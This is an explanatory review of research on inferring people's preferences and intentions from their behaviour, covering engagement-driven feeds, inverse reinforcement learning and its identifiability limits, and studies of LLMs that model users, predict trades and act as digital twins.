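*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, who reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, who cares whether the visit is worth the time. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. But each post has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next post automatically. The reflective self decides whether to leave only when a post fails to tempt the impulsive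 self.

Let v be the average value of a post that the reflective self still wants, and W the value of the time it takes. The assumptions then give these averages for a visit:

posts seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = v ÷ (1 − q) − W × posts seen

The first part of the top formula is the number of posts she wants, and the second is the number she sees after she has had enough. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

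| Version of the feed | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Posts seen | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More worthwhile | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More tempting | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 5 | 11 | 16 | −1 |

A platform that tested a more worthwhile feed and a more tempting one would see visits lengthen from five posts to nine with either feed. But the more worthwhile feed would nearly double the value of a visit, while the more tempting one would cut it by 40%.

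Recording millions more visits would not necessarily reveal what users want. Suppose one user wants five posts on average and sees two extra, while another wants three and sees four extra. This swaps the values of p and q in the formulas but leaves the probability of every visit length unchanged, so the platform would see the same pattern of visits from both users, even though a visit is worth 8 to one and 2 to the other. Similar ambiguities can arise whenever someone infers goals from choices alone.

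Return visits say something about what a user wants, since her reflective self decides whether to open the app. But in the model she keeps returning as long as a visit is worth more than her time. A platform could make its feed steadily more tempting and see only longer visits until their net value to her fell below zero and she suddenly quit. This could happen even if the company cared only about her happiness and sold no advertising, because its mistake is in how it interprets her behaviour.

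Kleinberg and colleagues treat what users prefer on reflection as what they really want. That seems right for someone who regrets losing an evening to videos. It is less obvious for someone who enjoys comedies but feels she ought to prefer documentaries.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a similar distinction on real readers. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles. They trained a separate set of models to predict each kind of answer from how people responded to other articles, including which ones they saved for later. In a new experiment, they randomly assigned 6,488 people to receive a recommendation based on actual preferences, a recommendation based on ideal preferences, or a random article.

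The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of preference led to different recommendations. Of those offered the "actual" article, the one they were predicted to actually want, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" article. Everyone then had to read the article they were offered. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the "actual" article enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52), but readers of the "ideal" article felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and rated their time as better spent (4.26 against 3.87).

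A system that learned only from clicks would have favoured the article that left people feeling worse off. The same experiment also shows that behaviour can help predict what people prefer on reflection, once some people have said what their reflective preferences are.

### Why stated preferences also mislead

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, partly because people may give answers that make them look good. Khambatta and colleagues' results are open to this objection. Someone who says she would ideally read about personal finance has the same reason to say afterwards that the article did her good, and the researchers did not check whether anyone's finances improved.

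In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to choose news for an invented person instead of for themselves, to reduce the temptation to give answers that made them look good. Participants chose more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement did, and thought their selection was more satisfying. But people may be stricter about what a stranger should read than about what they want to read themselves. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

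General values are even less direct evidence of which posts someone wants to see. Someone may rank caring for others first and still open X to read about football. The negative correlation that Epstein and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that people disliked what the algorithm gave them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested feeds that let users set the weight of each value, but those weights may also not match the posts users want to see.

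Giving people what they ask for can also narrow what they see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten that the person most wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side as before.

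The small pool of tweets may have made this worse, because the algorithm had chosen about half of them and the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could become "value echo chambers", but guessed that many people would ask for a diverse feed if they thought about it.

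A feed may also change the preferences that a later survey records. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, so the influence may depend on the platform. Where a feed does influence opinions, a user who says she wants more posts like the ones she has been seeing may be describing a preference the feed helped create.

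## Can behaviour alone settle what someone wants?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, a satisfied user and a tempted one can leave identical records. The same difficulty arises outside social media, and researchers have studied it most closely in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions. A reward is a number representing how much a person values an action or its result. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists separately developed nearly the same method under different names.

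Anyone who uses IRL to learn what someone prefers needs to find the true reward, but some other uses don't require it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert can use any reward that makes it perform well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of learned from 110 million trips on Google Maps, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Drivers benefit from a better route even if the model is wrong about why they avoid a hill.

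### From choices to preferences

Most IRL methods assume that people choose better options more often, though not always. The usual version is the logit formula:

P(chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

If two options have equal value, the modelled probability of choosing either one is 50%. The probability of choosing the better option rises to 73% if its value is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. If a choice has later consequences, an option's value includes the rewards it leads to, with later rewards counting for less.

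The randomness has two standard explanations. Economists usually assume that a person always picks the best option, but that each option's value also depends on passing influences that only she can observe. Computer scientists often assume that she gets some benefit from varying her choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching settings the two accounts give exactly the same probabilities, so no one can tell them apart from a record of choices alone.

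Under the logit formula, a researcher can infer the gap in value between two options by taking the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses one over the other. Suppose a woman chooses soup over salad 73% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1, so she seems to value soup about 1 unit more than salad.

But the soup is next to the door, and she may never have looked closely at the salad. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, allows for both possibilities:

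log-odds = default + attention × preference

The default is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as habit or position. Attention is how much the real difference between the options affects the choice. The table gives four explanations of her lunches and what each predicts if the café swaps the two dishes and the default pull moves to the salad.

| Default pull towards soup | Attention | Preference for soup | Chooses soup now | Chooses soup after the swap |
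|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 73% | 5% |

She may like soup a little, like it a lot, have no preference or prefer salad. Recording more lunches would narrow the margin of error on the 73% estimate, from about 9 percentage points either way after 100 lunches to below 0.1 after a million, but all four explanations would still fit. Xing proves that this holds generally. A researcher can pick any preferences and levels of attention and match the choices exactly by setting each default to the log-odds minus attention times preference.

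Beck and Chang's three sets of knowledge-tracing parameters looked just as impossible to tell apart until other researchers used the order of each pupil's answers. The order of the lunches can't help in the same way, because in Xing's formula the three quantities affect each choice only through one combined number.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Rewards can remain ambiguous even when a person has no habits and pays full attention. Suppose a woman can turn left at her gate, towards a park, or right, towards a bus stop. Both routes take her to the office, and she chooses each half the time. She may not care which way she goes, in which case every reward is zero. Or turning left may have a reward of 4.5 for her, and walking out of the park a reward of −5. If she counts a reward one step later at 90% of its value, the −5 counts as −4.5 at her gate and cancels the reward for turning left.

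This is an example of potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing behaviour:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount and Φ is any number the researcher assigns to each state. In the example, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for the park and 0 everywhere else. A person gives back on leaving a state whatever she gained by entering it, so the added terms cancel along any route, except for one that depends on where she started. That term changes the value of every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so her choices stay the same.

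The ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. If people follow the logit formula, and the researcher knows their discount and where each action leads, all the rewards that fit their behaviour rank every course of action in the same order. Suppose, though, that the council builds a footbridge from the left turn straight to the office. If she doesn't care about the route, she will still turn left half the time. If turning left is worth 4.5 to her, she will now turn left 99% of the time, because she no longer has to walk out of the park. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the three standard choice models can guarantee correct predictions once actions lead to different places.

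Rawat and Rust describe an even simpler reward that fits any behaviour perfectly. A researcher can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This amounts to claiming that people do everything for its own sake.

Economists often get round the problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every situation, for instance that buying nothing is always worth zero. Only one set of rewards then fits the behaviour. If the assumption is wrong, the model will fit past behaviour just as well, but the rewards will be wrong, and its predictions about new situations may be wrong too.

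### Telling wants from mistakes

All these methods assume a rule for how people turn wants into actions. A more ambitious method would also learn this rule from behaviour, and so discover a person's wants and weaknesses together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose a chess player loses in 40 moves. She may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument treats all behaviour this way, as the joint product of a reward and a "planner", the rule that turns rewards into actions. At least three kinds of explanation are then always available:

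- She plans perfectly, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever the rewards are.
- She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planner reliably works against her.

These explanations sound absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations in favour of simpler ones. One way to measure an explanation's simplicity is by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Any full explanation of her behaviour must reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The explanations in which she plans perfectly or wants nothing add only a line or two to that program, such as "reward these actions" or "ignore the rewards". The true explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes, so it will probably be longer. The explanation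 with reversed wants only adds two minus signs to the true one, so it is almost the same length. Searching for the shortest program therefore can't be relied on to find the true explanation.

People can work out what others want because they already assume a good deal about human beings, for instance that someone who snatches her hand from a hot pan didn't want to burn it. The theorems allow such assumptions, but these have to come from somewhere other than the record of behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions an attempt by Rohin Shah and others to learn people's biases from how they handled several similar tasks. Shah's team concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

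### How accurate must the assumptions be?

No simple formula describes human choice exactly, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out the exact limits for the standard models. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no departure from that assumption.

The logit model will still identify the best actions for someone who departs from its formula, provided that she takes the best action more often than any other. A woman who prefers salad but takes soup on 73% of days does not meet this condition. If the aim is to rank every course of action, the only error that does not affect the result is a wrong assumption about how consistently she chooses. This error multiplies all the rewards by the same number, so their order stays the same.

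Other small errors can do much more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one if a model is even slightly wrong about how much someone discounts future rewards or about where actions lead.

Potential shaping helps explain why. Suppose the woman at her gate gets a reward of 900 for turning left and −1,000 for then walking out of the park. At her real discount of 0.90 these cancel (900 − 900), so she turns left half the time. A researcher who assumes a discount of 0.91 could explain this by setting every reward to zero. But someone with her real rewards and a discount of 0.91 would lose 10 by turning left (900 − 910) and would almost never do it. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount can make this much difference.

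Opposite rewards can also produce nearly identical behaviour. If one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 and another prefers coffee by the same amount, the first chooses tea 50.025% of the time and the second chooses it 49.975% of the time. A slight flaw in the choice model could reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases. The park example needs huge rewards that almost cancel out, and few people have such strong competing feelings about a walk to work. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of rewards a model considers might avoid some of the problems, provided that the set still includes the true reward.

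Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, though they also begin with a worst case. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the model of how they choose can make the inferred reward wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. The researchers built this case by inventing a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data and normally everywhere else, which is unlikely in practice.

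They then proved that, under certain conditions, the expected error in the reward stays within a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the choice model

The number c measures how sharply the probability of a choice depends on the reward. Halving the error in the choice model halves the limit, so better psychology would lead to better inferences. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further won't make the action attractive again. The condition often holds, but the researchers give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

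They also tested the idea on a video game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and most of them underestimated gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then tried to infer the landing pad's location from the model's behaviour. The estimates improved as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect play with a more realistic account of how people played.

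That result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward would fit the data best, which removes the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. Their optimism is therefore most convincing when a researcher already knows roughly what someone is trying to do and has only a few details to fill in. It is much less convincing when the researcher has to discover from scratch what a person wants.

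### When the difference is hard to see

A choice model can also go wrong because people notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose half of customers choose each of two phone contracts, one of which has an expensive clause on page 30. The logit formula would imply that customers value the contracts equally, but those who had read page 30 might strongly prefer the contract without the clause.

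Low attention makes preferences expensive to detect. According to Xing, the number of choices needed to tell which of two options a person prefers grows in proportion to

1 ÷ (attention² × preference²)

If attention falls by half, a researcher needs about four times as many choices. If it falls to zero, no number is enough.

Uneven attention can even lead a researcher to rank the options in the wrong order. Xing gives an example in which option A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The last figure is higher because the difference between B and C is easy to see. Most people choose the better option in every pair, but when a researcher fits one score to each option with the logit formula, B scores about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C 0. B comes out ahead of A because it beats C by a much wider margin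 than A does.

If one score per option explained people's choices, the log-odds of choosing A over C would equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C. Xing tested this rule on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. Violations of the rule made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the rule held. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

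Giving each AI model a single score does not fully explain the votes, though the misfit was small. The cause is less certain, because the votes came from many people asking many different questions, and combining them could produce the same inconsistencies even if every voter paid attention. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side instead of leaving them out.

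Extra measurements, such as response time, might help to distinguish a close call from a hidden difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The right answer was known, so Xing could measure how much each choice revealed about the bars. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

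People were also more likely to choose a bar the longer they looked at it. Each extra second went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in the bar itself. But people may look longer at what they are already about to choose. Judging angles is also much simpler than deciding what one wants. Someone may choose a contract quickly because she hasn't read it.

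### Ways to settle the question

A researcher can make some predictions without knowing a person's true reward. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping fit the same behaviour, and if the researcher adds the same known bonus for an action to each of them, they all still lead to the same prediction about what the person does next. The woman at her gate would respond the same way to a bonus for turning left whether her other rewards were all zero or cancelled out. Rawat and Rust cite research that identifies wider classes of predictions that are the same whichever of these rewards is the true one. A researcher can make such predictions from passive observation alone, as long as the choice model is right, but they don't show why she will act that way.

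Watching the same person in different environments can reveal more about what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in each. The new footbridge creates a second environment, and the woman's choices after it opens would show whether she had cared about the park. Observation is enough if such changes happen by themselves. The researcher still has to assume that her wants stayed the same and that the choice model is correct.

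Often the helpful change doesn't happen on its own, so someone has to make it. The café could swap the soup and the salad. If the woman then chose soup 27% of the time, her earlier choices would have come from the default. If she still chose it 73% of the time, the default could not explain them, but she might have a weak preference and full attention or a strong preference and little attention. To tell these apart, the café could ask her to taste both dishes before choosing. If tasting got her full attention, a woman with the strong preference in the table would choose soup 98% of the time, while one with the weak preference would stay at 73%.

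Irrationality can make preferences easier to infer as well as harder. If someone always chooses the option she prefers, her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. If she sometimes makes mistakes, their frequency does show this, because she makes fewer when the difference is large. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found similar benefits from more systematic biases. In one simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences. Short-sighted drivers tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged. Watching the most short-sighted drivers removed about half of the uncertainty about which of four sets of preferences they had, while watching the far-sighted ones removed almost none.

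The benefit depends on knowing how people are irrational. When Chan and colleagues treated simulated people with systematic biases, including drivers, as if they were just inconsistent, the inferences were sometimes worse than the initial guess. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even if its strength was wrong. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a record of behaviour can't reveal the type of bias unless the researcher already knows something about what the person wants. The simulations avoided this difficulty because the researchers had chosen the preferences themselves. With real people, researchers can learn about biases by setting the goal in an experiment, for example by paying people to win a game.

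It would be quicker to ask the woman at the café whether she likes the soup. This also goes beyond passive observation, but answering a question is still behaviour, so the researcher needs an assumption about how her answers relate to what she wants. She may say yes out of politeness, just as she may take the soup out of habit. But the soup's position near the door is much less likely to affect what she says about it than whether she picks it up. If she says she prefers salad but still takes soup on most days, the researcher has good reason to suspect that she takes it by default. Records of her lunches alone could not have provided that reason, however many there were.

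## Do large language models infer intentions better?

Inferring intentions from a record of behaviour requires assumptions about people that the record can't supply. Large language models (LLMs) are a new source of these assumptions. People have written a lot about wanting things, putting them off and giving them up, and an LLM trained on that writing can apply what it learned to someone whose records it has never processed.

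For the shopper who checked the delivery charge twice and left without the lamp, the two-state model could only divide its probability between "browsing" and "buying". Given the same five events, an LLM can suggest that she probably found delivery too expensive, even though no modeller listed that state in advance. It doesn't need data from thousands of earlier visits, and if it also has an email that mentions her payday, it can use that without anyone redesigning the model.

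This flexibility has drawbacks. Nobody can list the assumptions an LLM makes about shoppers, whereas the hidden Markov model's assumptions are explicit, such as that buyers open the shipping page eight times as often as browsers. The LLM's assumptions also describe people in general, so they may not fit this shopper. A sentence like "she is careful with money" is also harder to score than a prediction that she will buy, because it is vague and true of many people.

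LLMs can clearly make some inferences that older models couldn't attempt. It is less clear whether their inferences are more accurate, because few studies have compared LLMs and older models on the same people.

### From screenshots to statements about a person

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambitious example, the General User Model. It monitors everything a person does on a computer and keeps a list of statements about that person, each with a confidence score.

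1. When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot. A model that accepts images transcribes what is on the screen and describes what the person did.
2. A filter blocks material that the person probably wouldn't want the system to keep, such as a bank password.
3. An LLM writes an explanation of what the activity suggests, then a statement about the person, and rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10.
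4. The system searches its earlier statements for related ones, giving more weight to recent ones.
5. The LLM rewrites the related statements in the light of the new one, and can raise or lower their confidence.

If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with full confidence that the person has been invited to a friend's wedding, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need to buy or rent a suit. The second is a guess about a need the person has not expressed.

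The LLM generates its confidence scores directly, without a formula linking them to the evidence like the filtering equations in a hidden Markov model. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the system assigned a confidence of 6 out of 10 to the claim that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After it detected the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it assigned a confidence of 10 to the claim that recipes regularly distracted the user. Two observations are weak evidence that this happened regularly, and they don't justify certainty.

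Shaikh and colleagues mainly tested the system on email. Eighteen people each ran it on their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements. On average, they called 76% of the statements correct. Every statement with the highest confidence was correct. Two simpler versions, which couldn't search their earlier statements, did about as well, at 73% and 74%. But when participants compared the versions' statements directly, they preferred the full system's 62% of the time.

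The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the version that revised its statements without searching for related ones. That is a large improvement, but giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18. The confidence scores were therefore only slightly more useful than knowing how often the system was right overall.

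A second test used screenshots, which are closer to the system's intended use. Five people who knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance ran the system on their own computers for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled statements correct, but the system's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 50%.

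Shaikh and colleagues call these scores calibrated, and point out that the errors came from too little confidence in correct statements. They consider this safer than too much confidence, which is reasonable if a program will act on the statements. But a program that discards statements with low confidence would throw away many correct ones.

The 76% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some of the statements that participants judged correct are true of many people, such as that one person valued their privacy and that another was aware of the risks of investing. One participant praised the system by saying that people should use it instead of asking for zodiac signs, but horoscopes also seem accurate to people they weren't written for. The researchers could have shown each participant some statements about somebody else. If participants had judged 60% of those correct, the 76% would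 be much less impressive.

Some errors occurred because the system treated everything in a participant's inbox as evidence about them. One participant received a phishing email, and the system inferred with fairly high confidence that they were interested in its subject. An email that a person receives is weaker evidence of their intentions than something they do.

### Predicting real decisions

Checking predictions against people's later decisions is a more demanding test than asking people whether they agree with the predictions, because they may agree with one just because it sounds right. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and each trade is recorded under the address of a digital wallet. The researchers gave 11 LLMs information about 2,000 wallets and asked them to predict which outcome a wallet would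 end up backing in a given market, and whether its next trade would be a purchase or a sale.

GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on both. The table gives its scores with three kinds of information, below the benchmark's score for predictions made with no history.

| Information given | Outcome backed | Purchase or sale |
|---|---|---|
| The market or trade only | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| The wallet's recent decisions | 70.8% | 75.4% |
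| A written profile of the wallet's behaviour | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Relevant behaviour by other wallets | 71.0% | 68.9% |

A wallet's history made a large difference to the predictions, and the best way to present it depended on what was being predicted. A written profile helped most in predicting a wallet's final side, which probably depends on lasting habits. It helped less in predicting the next trade, perhaps because a summary leaves out the wallet's recent activity.

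The model rankings also depended on the measure. Claude Opus 4 came close to GPT-5.4 in accuracy, with 71.5% for the outcome backed and 75.0% for trades. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, reached 71.2% for the outcome but only 64.6% for trades. When the models predicted how one-sided a wallet's final holdings would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's lowest average error was 0.18, compared with 0.08 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

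Examples from other wallets helped GPT-5.4 predict the final outcome about as much as the wallet's own recent decisions did, so some of the gain may come from learning how traders on this site usually behave rather than from understanding one trader. The main comparison also lacks a simple rule such as "this wallet will do what it usually does", which would predict a wallet that nearly always buys accurately without an LLM.

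These are predictions of actions, and Yang and colleagues say that the side a wallet takes is not a direct measure of what its owner believes. Suppose a share costs 20 cents and pays a dollar if a candidate wins. A trader who gives the candidate a 30% chance has good reason to buy it, even though she expects the candidate to lose. Some wallets may also not belong to one person. The researchers used only data up to December 2025 because trading rose sharply the next month, perhaps as more of it was automated.

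### What people were thinking while they worked

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can infer people's thoughts. They recorded 120 sessions in which 54 people did open-ended tasks using unfamiliar features of programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel, while saying aloud what they were doing and thinking. Eight models then received 32 still images from each clip, without the sound, and answered four kinds of question.

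| Question | Simple strategy | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of nine states is the person in? | 11% (guessing) | 44.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Which of four goals does the person have right now? | 25% (guessing) | 71.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Does the person need help? | 66% (always "yes") | 69.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Which of four kinds of help would suit them? | 25% (guessing) | 55.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

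The models did best on immediate goals, which are often visible on the screen. If someone is dragging coloured bars around a slide, "create a progress bar" is a good guess. The models also chose from four possible goals, which is much easier than naming a goal without options.

The models were much worse at telling when people were struggling. Their most common mistake with the nine states was to classify frustration, or an attempt to find out what had gone wrong, as confident work or exploration. Yang and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps pressing "undo" and may be either confused or comparing two versions of a design. The images look much the same in both cases, and only her commentary shows which it is.

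Most of the models rarely predicted that anyone needed help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did predict it, it was right 88% of the time, but it identified only 9% of the clips in which people needed help, so its overall accuracy was 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 78% of those clips and was the only model to beat always answering "yes", though by just four percentage points or so.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to write the wrong options and to draft the correct answers from the participants' commentary. People then checked these answers, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of the draft questions about help. But checkers who start from a model's draft may accept a plausible reading that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

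The researchers also told the models what state the person was in, and GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether the person needed help rose from 50% to 88%. This gain is less impressive because anyone told that a person is frustrated can guess that help would be welcome. When the researchers also gave the models the person's goal, the accuracy of the weakest model, InternVideo2.5, in choosing the right kind of help rose from 24%, which was no better than guessing, to 74%. The goal and the correct answer came from the same commentary, so a model might often have found the answer by matching words, without using the images.

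These results suggest that a correct reading of someone's state and goal would be very useful to an assistant, but the models had difficulty getting that reading from the images. The newest Claude model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Are the claimed interests in the record?

An LLM can also invent something that the record doesn't support. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *GISTBench*, asked eight open-weight models to list people's interests from their use of a short-video platform, and to cite the videos behind each interest. After another LLM had removed irrelevant citations, a claim counted as supported if the remaining videos met one of these conditions:

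- at least two deliberate positive actions, such as likes or shares
- at least three long views
- one deliberate positive action and two long views

Too many skipped videos on the same subject cancelled the claim.

Related interests counted as one category, so a model couldn't score three times for claiming that someone liked basketball, the NBA and LeBron James. On the main dataset, 82% of the categories that DeepSeek-R1 claimed had enough support, but it found only 44% of the categories that at least one tested model could support. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 78% and 61%. All the models missed supported categories more often than they claimed unsupported ones. Unsupported claims usually failed because the models had cited too few positive actions, which suggests that they were poor at counting evidence.

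The people in this dataset were synthetic. To protect privacy, the researchers built each one by mixing records from at least ten real users with similar interests. They therefore also tested the models on 593 real users who had stated their interests in a survey.

In that test, 62% of DeepSeek-R1's claimed interests matched what users had said, as did 59% of GPT-OSS-120B's. But only 32% of GPT-OSS-120B's claims about these users had enough support in the record, so many claims that failed the evidence rule must have matched what users had said. The rule may be too strict for people with short records, or the model may have made good guesses based on which interests usually go together, and the rule is designed to reject such guesses.

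The researchers report a correlation of 0.67 between the survey's ranking of the eight models and the ranking from their own measures. With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time, so it is modest evidence that checking the record can replace asking the user. A claim supported by the record shows only that someone engaged with a subject. For example, the record would strongly support the claim that someone is interested in celebrity gossip even if she watches it compulsively and wishes she could stop.

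### Can an LLM stand in for one person?

If LLMs are good at understanding individuals, giving them much more information about someone should help them predict what that person will say next. Studies of digital twins test this. A digital twin is an LLM that is given data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. The data usually come from surveys rather than behavioural traces, so these studies don't test whether an LLM can interpret clicks.

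In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) published their plans in advance and then ran 19 studies on real people and their digital twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

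The researchers measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.817 for the same people reproducing their own answers to an earlier set of questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that an LLM that knew only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and political party, did about as well as the full twins, scoring 0.746. An LLM with no information about the person scored 0.734.

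The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.197 across the outcomes, which accounts for about 4% of the variance. On this measure, twins with all 500 answers were better than demographic twins at predicting which people would score higher than others.

A twin can have high accuracy but low correlation, because answers near the average keep its errors small. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A twin that always answers 5 is wrong by 1.2 points on average, so its accuracy is 0.80, but it can't distinguish between them. In one of the 19 studies, on people's feeling of lacking control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

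The LLM twins' correlation of 0.197 is low, but so were the correlations Peng and colleagues got from an older method, boosted trees, trained on the same personal data. Unlike the twins, the trees can't predict answers to a new question until some people have answered it. They needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 their correlation stayed below 0.29. So LLMs have an advantage when a question is new, but the older method does better once a few hundred people have answered it.

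#### Different ways to build a twin

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They held back 183 questions and compared 60 ways of building the twins, which varied in the model, the amount and format of the information, and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.59. Both results came from giving the model all the available answers in their original form and letting it reason first.

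More information improved the predictions, with diminishing returns. Going from basic demographic facts to all the available answers raised the average correlation by 0.22 and accuracy by about five percentage points. Choosing the questions on which people differed most was no better than choosing questions at random.

The format affected accuracy. Replacing the original answers with a written summary shortened the text by almost two thirds but lost detail. For example, when asked if she got annoyed when others distracted her, one woman answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary said only that she did not get annoyed. *BehaviorBench* found a similar problem when profiles replaced recent trades. Letting the models reason first improved the correlation for two of the three, but made Qwen 3 about 21 times slower.

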